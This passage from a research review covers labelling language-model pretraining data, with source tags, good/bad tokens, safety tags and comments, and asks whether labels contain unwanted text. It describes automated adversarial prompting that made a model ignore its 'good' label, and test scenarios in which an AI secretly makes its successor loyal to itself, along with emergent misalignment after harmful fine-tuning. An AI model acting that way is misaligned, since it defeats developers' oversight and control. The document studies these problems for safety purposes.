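If the effect carries over to natural language, a model trained with labels may be worse at telling from the text alone what kind of source it is reading. This would weaken the part of the safety case that relies on which sources the model trusts. Suppose a model has learned from labelled pages that a certain kind of site is unreliable. When someone pastes in two sentences from such a site, that lesson helps only if the model recognizes what kind of site they came from. A long prompt doesn't necessarily help, because the instructions and conversation around a pasted passage give little evidence of its source.

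However, the grammar makes recognizing the source harder than usual. Its 32 sources all use the same few symbols, so a run of five reveals little about which source it came from. In English, five words are often enough to tell a court judgment from a football forum.

The two Lausanne studies offer some evidence from real text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared unlabelled prompts with and without worked examples.

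| Label in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| All of these | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Address, then cooldown (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Six of the seven models trained with labels did better when given examples, while the two trained without labels did not change. Without examples, every labelled model except the one with plain addresses scored below standard training, by at most 0.9 points. This is the same pattern as with the grammar, but much milder.

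The differences are small, though, and each comes from a single run. Examples also show a model how to answer, so the improvement may have nothing to do with recognizing sources. Judging by the grammar, the most detailed labels should do the most harm, but here the quality score, which had only three values, did worse than the full address.

The probes in *Beyond URLs* suggest the opposite, since they did worst on the standard model. But they read the network's state at the hundredth token, by which point the gap in the grammar had also largely closed. They show that labels need not harm recognition in longer passages, and may even improve it. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the probes at the fifth, tenth and twentieth tokens.

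### Whether cooldown or mixed training solves the problem

Mixing labelled and unlabelled text prevents the collapse that Gao and colleagues found, but it did not preserve the model's ability to recognise a text's source in Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiment, where half of all training texts were unlabelled. A cooldown, which removes the labels for the last part of training, might work better because the model then has to infer the source of every text. Higuchi and colleagues did not try one. MeCo uses a cooldown, but its main scores come from prompts with five examples, so they are weak evidence about short prompts. In the Lausanne replication, MeCo scored half a point below standard training when the prompt had no examples, but the replication also failed to find MeCo's usual gain. Adding a cooldown to the grammar experiment would take little compute, since the models are small,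 and would test more directly whether a cooldown preserves recognition.

A cooldown may not always be necessary to prevent the collapse. Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, labelled each page by source type, content type and how long its information stays valid, for example "Academic", "Reference" and "Evergreen". They trained the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on a further 8 billion tokens with these labels. Tested without labels, it averaged 53.5 on their ten tests, compared with 52.4 before the extra training and 51.6 after the same amount of extra training on unlabelled text. This model had already learned to handle unlabelled text, and 8 billion tokens is little next to the 160 billion it had seen before. But Li and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch, using a recipe they describe as having no cooldown stage, and these beat models trained the standard way on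 most tests.

The labels may explain why this result differs from MeCo's collapse. This study's labels allow only 440 combinations, far fewer than the web domains MeCo uses as labels, so the model still has to infer much of what it needs from the text. Labels that revealed the least also did the least harm in the grammar experiment.

Castillo and colleagues instead train the model to supply its own labels. Each label is a set of features, such as topics or styles, that describes the next stretch of text, about 256 tokens long. As well as predicting tokens, the model learns to predict which of 844 features will appear in that stretch. This trains it directly on the second factor, the estimate that got worse in the grammar. When the model generates text, it uses its own predictions as the label unless someone supplies a different one.

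Without a label, the model may still do badly with short prompts, because it has only the prompt to predict from. Castillo and colleagues also splice together stretches of training text so that the earlier words reveal less about what comes next and the model relies more on its labels. This should strengthen steering, but it also makes the labels harder to predict.

### How a marker changes what the model memorizes

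Labels can also affect what a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies that gave details such as each person's date of birth, university and employer. They measured how many bits of this information a model stored per parameter. One-eighth of the training text was useful, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training.

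The junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts to about a twentieth of what it was without junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography, the junk cut capacity only by half. With the token and 300 repetitions of each fact, the model stored as much as it had from 100 repetitions without junk. The model learned to prioritize memorizing the marked text without being given the token's meaning. Junk did no harm when it consisted of the same 1,000 biographies repeated many times, so the damage came from facts that appeared too rarely to learn.

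Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that domain names would work the same way on real text, with the model learning on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. But "useful" text in their experiments is only text that is repeated, and the biographies are neither true nor false. A domain name would presumably help the model just as much in learning falsehoods that a site repeated.

In the experiment, only the useful biographies had the token, so its absence identified junk. If developers labeled only their most trusted sources, a model might learn to treat all unlabeled text, including an ordinary user's prompt, as less worth remembering. Dropping labels at random, as the Lausanne researchers did, avoids this because a missing label then carries no information about the source.

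## Labelling text by how acceptable it is

A preference label records how acceptable a text is, rather than its source. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) marked nearly every sentence of the training text as "good" or "bad", then asked the finished model for "good" text only. Most later work of this kind builds on their experiment.

### How the marking works

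The experiment covered three kinds of unwanted text, each with its own automatic scorer.

| Unwanted text | Training text | Scorer | What makes a segment "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, books and other text | Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated | A probability of toxicity above about 0.0006 |
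| Personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, a program that looks for phone numbers, addresses, names and so on | Any item found |
| Poor Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, which checks code against the official style guide | Any violation |

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which makes it tiny by current standards. The procedure has four steps.

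1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and score each one.
2. Put a special "good" token in front of every segment that meets the threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest. Leave a random 1% of segments unmarked, which slightly improved general ability.
3. Train on the result. The tokens themselves count in the loss, so the model also learns to predict when a bad sentence is coming.
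4. To generate text, start with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

Korbak and colleagues found that marking sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents, the approach CTRL had used. This makes sense, because a long and harmless discussion may contain a single insult. One label for the whole document would mark either the insult as acceptable or the harmless text around it as unacceptable.

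### Other uses of the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training, which uses scores to label text, with several other ways of using scores. Below, xᵢ is a segment, cᵢ is its label and R(xᵢ) is its score, which is zero for a perfectly clean segment and negative for others. Each sum is a training objective to be maximized.

standard: Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier text)

conditional: Σ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ | earlier labels and text)

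filtering: the standard sum, but only over documents whose average score exceeds a threshold

unlikelihood: Σ over good segments of log p(xᵢ | earlier text) + α × Σ over tokens in bad segments of log(1 − p(token | earlier text))

reward-weighted regression: Σ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) × log p(xᵢ | earlier text)

Filtering drops the worst documents and repeats the others until the model has seen the same number of tokens.

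Unlikelihood training discourages the model from producing bad text by penalizing the probability it gives to each token in a bad segment. Before scaling by α, the penalty is 2.30 for a token given a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 for one given a probability of 0.1. A drawback is that the method also penalizes ordinary words, which make up most of an insult.

Reward-weighted regression makes the model imitate bad segments less strongly. For toxicity, scores ran from 0 to −1 and β was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still counted exp(−1), or 37%, as much as a clean one. Unsurprisingly, this method reduced toxicity only a little. Advantage-weighted regression, a variant that first subtracts the model's own prediction of the score, did about as poorly.

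### Cleaner text at little cost, except in code

Each finished model wrote 4,096 short samples without a prompt, and the scorer that had labelled the training data graded them. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. The score was still falling when conditional training ended, so more data might have lowered it further. Of the other methods, filtering came closest to conditional training overall, and it did better on Python style.

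For personal data, Korbak and colleagues also varied how early the labels arrived. The score here is the number of items per character.

| When the model saw labels | Items per character | Roughly one item every |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| Second half only | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| Last tenth only | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

A model could produce cleaner output simply because it is bad at writing. To check the language ability of the toxicity and personal-data models, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned them on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE, a standard set of tests.

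| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

In both columns, the differences between conditional and standard training are within noise, but the reward-weighted toxicity model scores not far above the 53.4 of a network with no pretraining. Conditional training was also slightly better than standard training at predicting the last word of a passage, although its samples used a somewhat narrower vocabulary.

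Code was the exception. On HumanEval, which tests whether programs written by the model work, every method that used the scores did worse than standard training, except filtering when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two weighted methods. The style checker doesn't check whether a program works, so a line labelled "bad" may well be correct.

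These results share a weakness because the same program, Detoxify, both labelled the training text and graded the output. A score of 0.0011 therefore means that Detoxify detected very little toxicity. If it misses some kind of abuse, it would have labelled that abuse "good" in the training text and also passed it in the output.

### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

A model that behaves well without a prompt may still behave badly when someone provokes it. To test this, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts to provoke the target model. They scored each prompt in a starting pool by how bad the target model's replies were. They then picked four prompts, favouring the most effective, showed them to InstructGPT as examples, and added the 20 new prompts it wrote to the pool. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole search ten times for each model.

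On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained models remained up to ten times better than the standard ones. On personal data, the conditional model took ten rounds to become as bad as a model with late labels was after one. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. With every method, the replies kept getting worse from round to round, with no clear plateau after the tenth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that their models are more robust than ordinary ones but not safe in every setting.

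The average also hides some bad failures. These are the scores of the single most effective prompt that the searches found.

| Task | Standard | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the worst prompt found for the conditional model did more damage than the worst one found for the standard model. This doesn't prove that labels made the worst case worse, because each model had a separate search and the standard model's search may have missed some of its weaknesses. The personal-data prompt was a list of five invented e-mail addresses at the same provider. A score of 0.058 means one item every 17 characters, about the length of an e-mail address, so the model was evidently continuing the list.

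The "good" token preceded this prompt, as it did in all these tests. In training, that token never preceded a sentence in which the scorer found an address. The model had therefore never seen the label and the text contradict each other in this way, and its output matched the text rather than the label. A developer's label describes the text that follows it, so anyone who writes that text can make the label false.

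### Labels in plain words, and PaLM 2

At about the same time, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tried the idea on larger models, without special tokens. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, they wrote the label as an ordinary sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. They counted samples scoring 0.5 or more as toxic and those below 0.1 as non-toxic, and labelled nine-tenths of each group. They left the 61% of samples in between unlabelled, so only about a third of the training data had a label.

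Each model continued about 100,000 sentence openings 25 times each, and the main measure was the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, putting the non-toxic sentence before the prompt reduced that chance by an average of 61% compared with standard training. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reduction was 69.5%, compared with 19.6% for a model trained on data in which clean samples replaced the toxic ones. The method therefore did not weaken with size, at least over this range. Without that sentence before the prompt, the smaller models' improvement was about 54 percentage points lower.

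Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried numerical labels and found that coarse scores worked better than exact ones. Writing "toxicity: 0.1" on half of the clean samples and "toxicity: 0.5" on nine-tenths of the toxic ones cut the chance of toxic output by 36% in their smallest setting. Writing each labelled sample's actual score, to two decimal places, cut it by only 7%. The later Lausanne work found the reverse for a different goal, with finer quality scores speeding up learning. A plausible reason is that steering needs one clear label attached to a lot of text, and exact scores spread the clean text over many labels that barely differ in meaning.

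In 2023, Google used labels of this type in PaLM 2, a major commercial model. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that surveys how companies prepare their data, reports that PaLM 2's developers identified toxic text with Perspective API and added control tokens. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the data. Google advertised the model as having "built-in control over toxic generation", but *Dolma* notes that the developers did not give enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method, including the score at which a text counted as toxic. PaLM 2 is therefore only weak evidence of how much labelling helps, although it is good evidence that labelling is practical at commercial scale.

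### Tags for the model to steer away from

The methods so far supply a good label and let the model follow it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead marked only harmful text and had the program that generates the output avoid text the model expected to carry the mark.

The mark is a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in each unsafe passage, up to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The model learns to predict the token along with the words, so the probability it gives the token at any point serves as an estimate of how unsafe the text is.

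Safe Beam Search then uses this estimate. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each by one token in various ways and retains the most probable results. The safe version first calculates how likely the tag is to be the next token after each extension. It discards the half with the highest tag probability and keeps the most probable of the rest. Generation takes more computation this way, because the model has to predict one token past every candidate, including those that are then discarded.

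The tags were the last of several measures that Maini and colleagues tested on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each model the usual instruction tuning, including safety examples, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind tends to weaken safety training. They then counted how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
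|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safe text, with milder unsafe text rewritten as lessons | 33.6% |
| The same, with dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | About 8% |

The tags thus removed more than half of what the other measures had left. Labelling the pretraining data may not account for all of this. Maini and colleagues do not separate the effect of the tags from that of the search that relies on them, and the tagged model, unlike the others, also received some tagged examples in instruction tuning. Testing the tagged model with ordinary generation, and reporting the result beside the 8%, would show what the labels do without the search.

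Adding tags only in instruction tuning left a success rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues compare this with the 8% and conclude that tags have to come early. However, they describe the late-tagged model as having had standard pretraining. If that means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the model also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the articles. It would then be fairer to compare the fall from 38.8% to 30% with late tags to the fall from 20% to 8% with early tags. Early tags still have the larger effect, but the difference is smaller than the gap between 30% and 8%.

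The other three measures hardly changed performance on nine general tests, which averaged 42.8 with raw text and 42.9 with all three. That comparison doesn't include the tagged model, so it can't show whether tags lower general performance. The paper is also inconsistent about excessive caution. Its introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness from needless refusals, but its results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

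### From a verdict to a comment

Two projects from 2026 replace the one-word verdict with more detailed labels. Castillo and colleagues, whose model predicts its own labels, wanted to avoid pretraining again whenever a new kind of behaviour turns out to matter. Their 844 features are meant to cover most of what users might ask for, and users decide for themselves what counts as "good" or "bad".

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also used the developer's judgement of the text, but wrote it out as comments. They ran the *Safety Pretraining* classifier over 500 billion tokens and treated a score of 3 or more, on its scale from 0 to 5, as harmful, which flagged 5.5% of the tokens. A language model then read part of each flagged document and wrote a first-person comment on it, averaging 53 tokens, guided by a list of principles that the team calls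 a constitution. The team inserted each comment at a random point in its document, after a special token that marks a change of speaker, and pretrained a model on both the document and the comment.

Unlike a tag, a comment can give a reason. It also creates a speaker for the finished assistant to resemble, since later training uses the same special token and style for the assistant's answers. Minder and colleagues report that models with 3 billion parameters trained this way followed the constitution and resisted attacks better than models trained on unlabelled or filtered text. Those comparisons don't show whether comments work better than plain "good" and "bad" tokens on the same documents.

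### What the labels cost

Judging how acceptable a text is requires a model to read it, whereas using its web address takes no extra computation. Running a network over a text takes about a third of the computation of training it on that text, because training also works backwards through the network to find the adjustments. Labelling therefore adds a fraction of the computation of one training pass, roughly equal to the size of the scorer divided by three times the size of the model being trained. The figures below use this rule of thumb, except the figure for topic phrases, which Gao and colleagues reported.

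| Label | What produces it | Cost relative to one pass of training |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Comes with the page | None |
| "Good" or "bad" (Korbak and colleagues) | A 124-million-parameter classifier, for a model of the same size | 33% |
| 844 features (Castillo and colleagues) | A 4-billion-parameter model, for one of 3 billion | 44% |
| Topic phrase (MeCo's variant) | A language model that writes the phrase | About 100%, or 1,500 GPU-hours |
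| Harm score from 0 to 5 (Maini and colleagues) | A 7-billion-parameter model and a small classifier, for a model of 1.7 billion | 140% |

These numbers are rough because they don't account for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, or for the long scoring instructions that Maini and colleagues' larger scorer processes with every document.

The percentages are high mainly because the trained models are so small. The classifier that used compute equal to a third of a training run for Korbak and colleagues would add about 0.5% to a run with 8.3 billion parameters, and less for a larger model. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a reader raised the expense and suggested that developers experiment with fine-tuning first and label a whole corpus only once they are sure what they want. The reply was that a small, fast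 scorer might take a fraction of the compute of pretraining, and that one set of labels can serve many training runs. Labels can be reused this way only if the developer's idea of acceptable text stays the same.

Written comments can also take little compute. Minder and colleagues' commenting model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and it processes parts of about a tenth of the documents. By the same rule, generating the comments takes a few per cent of the training run's compute, not counting the constitution included in every request.

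Cheaper labelling tends to be less accurate. Maini and colleagues found small language models unreliable as scorers, and the cheapest tools did worst. A profanity checker caught only 9% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini, their reference, rated moderately unsafe or worse.

### What wrong labels do

The scorer that Maini and colleagues chose takes the higher of two ratings, one from the 7-billion-parameter model and one from the small classifier. It caught 95% of the documents to which GPT-4o-mini gave any score above zero, but only 75% of those at 3 or more. It also flags some harmless text, which they accepted because they cared most about keeping harmful text out of the safe set. One scorer they rejected flagged an article about a student's robotic sunglasses for self-harm; the article opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Another flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergartens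 for illegal activity.

False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because harmful text is rare. Suppose that 1% of documents are really harmful, and that a classifier catches 75% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. (Only the 75% comes from the experiments; the other figures are for illustration.) Out of 10,000 documents:

| | Labelled "bad" | Labelled "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 | 25 |
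| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 570 documents labelled "bad", 87% are harmless. A model that learns these labels perfectly learns to associate "bad" mostly with whatever features led the classifier to flag harmless text.

The 25 missed documents limit how clean the "good" text can be. Conditional training teaches the model to imitate everything under a label, and 25 of the 9,430 "good" documents are harmful. The label has therefore reduced harmful text from 1% to 0.27%, a little less than fourfold, and more training will not improve on that. A classifier that caught 95% of harmful documents would allow a reduction of about nineteenfold. Korbak and colleagues' thirteenfold fall in toxicity is exempt from this limit only because Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the output, so the grading could not reveal what the labelling had missed.

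Missed documents also weaken the label when it conflicts with the text. If a passage is plainly abusive but labelled "good", the only similar training examples are abusive passages that the classifier missed, and those went on being abusive. Each one teaches the model to disregard the label when a developer most needs the model to follow it.

With tags, labelling mistakes instead affect which continuations the search discards. If harmless text is wrongly tagged in training, the model becomes more likely to predict the tag in similar harmless text, and the search then discards harmless continuations. If harmful text is left untagged, the tag becomes less likely in harmful text, so more of it gets through.

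Labelling mistakes tend to follow patterns, so a large corpus averages out fewer of them than if they were random, and "good" may no longer mean something close to acceptable. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective API is biased against marginalized communities, and they cite research finding that filters based on it remove text by African American authors. Labelling has the advantage of keeping such text in training, but a model that has seen a dialect mainly under the toxic label will avoid that dialect whenever someone asks for non-toxic text.

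A scorer can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. Korbak and colleagues' detector of personal data counts every name of a person, place or organization, so it treats a sentence about Napoleon in Moscow as "bad" in the same way as one with somebody's phone number. Part of the improvement on that task may only reflect text that mentions fewer names. In Maini and colleagues' scoring instructions, a brief mention of a crime or a weapon is enough for a 3. Much ordinary news would get that score, at which Minder and colleagues call a document harmful.

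A developer who labels text by toxicity also has to choose a threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered a large web corpus at three toxicity limits. A limit of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept only 22%. Labelling at the strictest of these limits would mark nearly four-fifths of the documents as "bad". Leaving the uncertain middle unlabelled, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, at least keeps borderline cases from making both labels less clear.

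False alarms do less harm in Minder and colleagues' design than they do with a tag. The team also added comments to an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so a comment is only weak evidence that a document is harmful. And because a larger model reads each passage before commenting, it can correctly identify a kindergarten worksheet that the classifier flagged by mistake. It can't correct the classifier's misses, though, unless they happen to be in the random sample.

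## Whether a label keeps unwanted text from shaping the model

A label contains a text if the model uses what it learned from that text only when the label is present, and otherwise behaves as if it had never read it. The second premise of the safety case depends on this, but most experiments on labelled pretraining don't test it. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" token in front of everything their model wrote, so their results only show how it behaves with a chosen label. Prabhumoye and colleagues did test their smaller models without a label, and toxic output was only about 7% less likely than with standard training, even though most toxic samples had been labelled in training. Their unlabelled text still included every sample of middling toxicity, which may partly explain why the reduction was so small.

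A proper test needs three models that differ only in how the developer treated the unwanted text, all tested without a label:

containment = (U − L) / (U − R)

Here U is the rate of unwanted behaviour when the model trained on the text without a label, L is the rate when it trained on the text with a label, and R is the rate when the developer removed the text before training. A result of 1 means that labelling protected default behaviour as well as removal did, and 0 means that labelling had no effect.

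### The argument for containment

At each step, training raises the score of the token that actually came next, with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a model gives an insult a probability of 0.2. If a label such as "abusive forum" raises that probability to 0.9, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Because the label already makes the insult likely, training on it changes the model's general behavior less. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes this explanation for a similar effect in fine-tuning.

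The explanation works only if the label already means something to the model. No label does at the start of pretraining, so abusive text initially changes the model as much with a label as without one. The model has to learn what abuse looks like from abusive text before a label can make abuse less surprising, and the loss doesn't require the network to limit the effects of that early learning to contexts where the label is present.

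The mixture identity gives another reason to expect containment, though not when every kind of text sometimes appears unlabelled. If only unwanted text is labelled, however, a missing label is evidence that the text is acceptable. Suppose 5% of a corpus is unwanted, and a classifier finds three-quarters of the unwanted text with no false alarms. If the developer labels only what the classifier found, 1.3% of the unlabelled text is unwanted. If the developer instead labels every text "good" or "bad" except for a random tenth, the figure is 5%, the same as in the whole corpus.

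By this reasoning, two remedies for missing labels weaken containment. Dropping labels at random and running a cooldown on an ordinary sample of the corpus both teach the model that unlabelled text can be of any kind. A developer who wants containment should use only acceptable text in the cooldown.

### The argument against it

A network uses largely the same parameters for every text. Abusive posts share a vocabulary with newspaper reports that quote them, and a novel about a scheming machine has much in common with one about a scheming courtier. Applying what the model learns from labelled text to similar unlabelled text, and the reverse, lowers the loss on both, so training does little to keep the two separate.

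Even an ideal predictor would still produce some unwanted behaviour. With one-sided labels, 1.3% of the unlabelled documents are unwanted. If a prompt is 50 times as likely to open an unwanted text as an acceptable one, the predictor would assign a 40% probability to an unwanted continuation. With random dropping, that probability would be 72%. The label therefore helps, but least with prompts that are more likely to open unwanted text.

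Containment also leaves the model able to produce the unwanted text. If it has learned to write abuse under a label, a user may get it to do so by finding the label or another input with the same effect.

### Text about misaligned AI

Much of the interest in containment concerns text about AI itself. An assistant is a language model continuing a text in which an AI answers a user, so the text about AIs in its training data may influence its answers. Fiction and safety research describe many misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers don't want, and a model may learn from them that AIs behave this way. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025).

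Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by changing how much text of this kind models read. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI, about 9% of the documents. Other models read the ordinary corpus plus invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a dangerous choice and takes either the bad option or the good one. In some runs, the team added these documents throughout training, and they made up about 1% of the tokens. In others, the team added them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, where they made up half the tokens.

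The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The team based its invented documents on the scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts, and wrote none about those drawn from a textbook, to see whether the effects would carry over. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the model had been post-trained and was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

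| Text about AI in pretraining | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

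Training text about AI affects how models answer these questions. Removing text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on the article scenarios, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the drop doesn't measure the harm of negative text alone. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text.

The questions may overstate the benefit of the good examples, because those documents state plainly what an AI should do in very similar situations. Stories about kind and loyal AIs improved the models' scores much less. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because the stories are mostly plot, or because a model of this size can't generalize from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices.

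### What later training changed

Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. All of the models had the same instruction tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the rate of misaligned choices was still 24 points lower for the model with good examples throughout than for the one trained on the ordinary corpus.

The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining surprisingly ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, at 20.9% against 33.5%, while the model trained on them only at the end was worse than both. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may give a model a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can target. They trained each model only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance. But if the result holds up, keeping bad examples from shaping a model's default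 behaviour could sometimes be a mistake, because post-training would have a less clear representation to target.

Next, the team fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. This harmless training generally left misalignment at the same level as after post-training.

None of the pretraining corpora consistently protected models against harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models developed emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example also behaves badly on unrelated questions. This included the filtered model, which was pretrained on almost no text about misaligned AI, so labelling such text perfectly probably would not have prevented the misalignment either.

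How much this matters for commercial models is open to dispute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, considers pretraining a "minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. Tice and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because their post-training was light by commercial standards and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people. Turner is also cautious, calling self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

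### Proposals to label it

*Alignment Pretraining* varies the data but leaves every document unlabelled, so it shows how large the problem is without testing labels as a solution. Turner's essay lists labelling as one remedy. The developer would label texts by how they portray AI, then ask the finished assistant for the favourable kind. The labels would serve both to keep unfavourable texts from shaping the model and to steer its output, and the steering could work even if those texts still shaped the model.

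*Conditioning Predictive Models*, the source of the proposal for date and address labels, addresses a different danger, which is that a model asked for advanced work may predict what a misaligned AI would write. It reports that GPT-3.5, given the heading "The future of AI", wrote an article and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". It argues that a model can predict a malign superintelligence without having seen examples of one, as long as it understands that such a system could exist. If so, labeling every story about misaligned AI would limit the stories' influence but would not stop the model from making this prediction.

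Tice and colleagues' runs suggest a cheap way to measure containment. Adding bad examples in the last billion tokens raised misaligned choices from 44.7% to 73.5%. A third run could put a label on each bad example, and a result closer to 44.7% would suggest better containment, though the result could fall outside that range if the label had some other effect. A full training run cost about $35,000, and this one would need less than a five-hundredth of the tokens. The model would have little time to learn what a new token meant, so an ordinary English sentence might work better as the label.

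The same team tried something like the reverse by introducing a new token as the name of a virtuous character in 28,872 stories, then telling the model that it was that character. This model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, but more than models trained on the invented articles. The team had also filtered text about AI from its corpus, which may explain part of the improvement.

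Closer tests have begun to appear. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) cite inoculation midtraining, which applies a "quarantine token" during midtraining, the late part of pretraining. They report that related cues in the surrounding text can reactivate the token, a leak one would expect from shared parameters.

### Inoculation prompting

The most thorough evidence on containment comes from fine-tuning. In inoculation prompting, developers take training examples that show an unwanted trait and precede them with an instruction to display that trait. They then test the model without the instruction.

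Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model then uses Spanish and capitals in response to unrelated requests too. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each training example, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time when trained without instructions, and never when the instruction preceded only the Spanish examples. This second setup resembles a corpus in which only the unwanted text has a label.

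The method also works on more harmful material. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented emergent misalignment from three sets of training examples, one of them insecure code. But the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction describes general malice, not bad programming. A label may therefore limit the influence of only those traits of a text that it describes.

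Several experiments support the idea that the label must make the text less surprising. Neither a meaningless string nor a harmless sentence about writing code prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. As a label, "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the plain instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than the one about capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found across four settings that the instructions that best brought out a behaviour before training also contained it best.

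Containment therefore requires more of a label than faster learning does. MeCo's hashed domain names mean nothing in themselves, yet they sped up learning as well as readable ones did. For containment, a label would first have to acquire a meaning during pretraining, as "Bob" did. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to bring out harmful traits beforehand, perhaps because a finished assistant refuses such requests. Pretraining may avoid this problem, since the model hasn't yet learned to refuse.

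*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers another explanation for part of the effect. Any fixed prompt in training can teach a model to behave one way when the prompt is present and another way when it is absent, whatever the prompt says. A label can still contain unwanted behaviour this way, but the model may then show everything it learned from the labelled examples only when the label is present, including what the developer wanted it to learn. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next sometimes recovered the wanted traits, but it often weakened the suppression of the unwanted ones.

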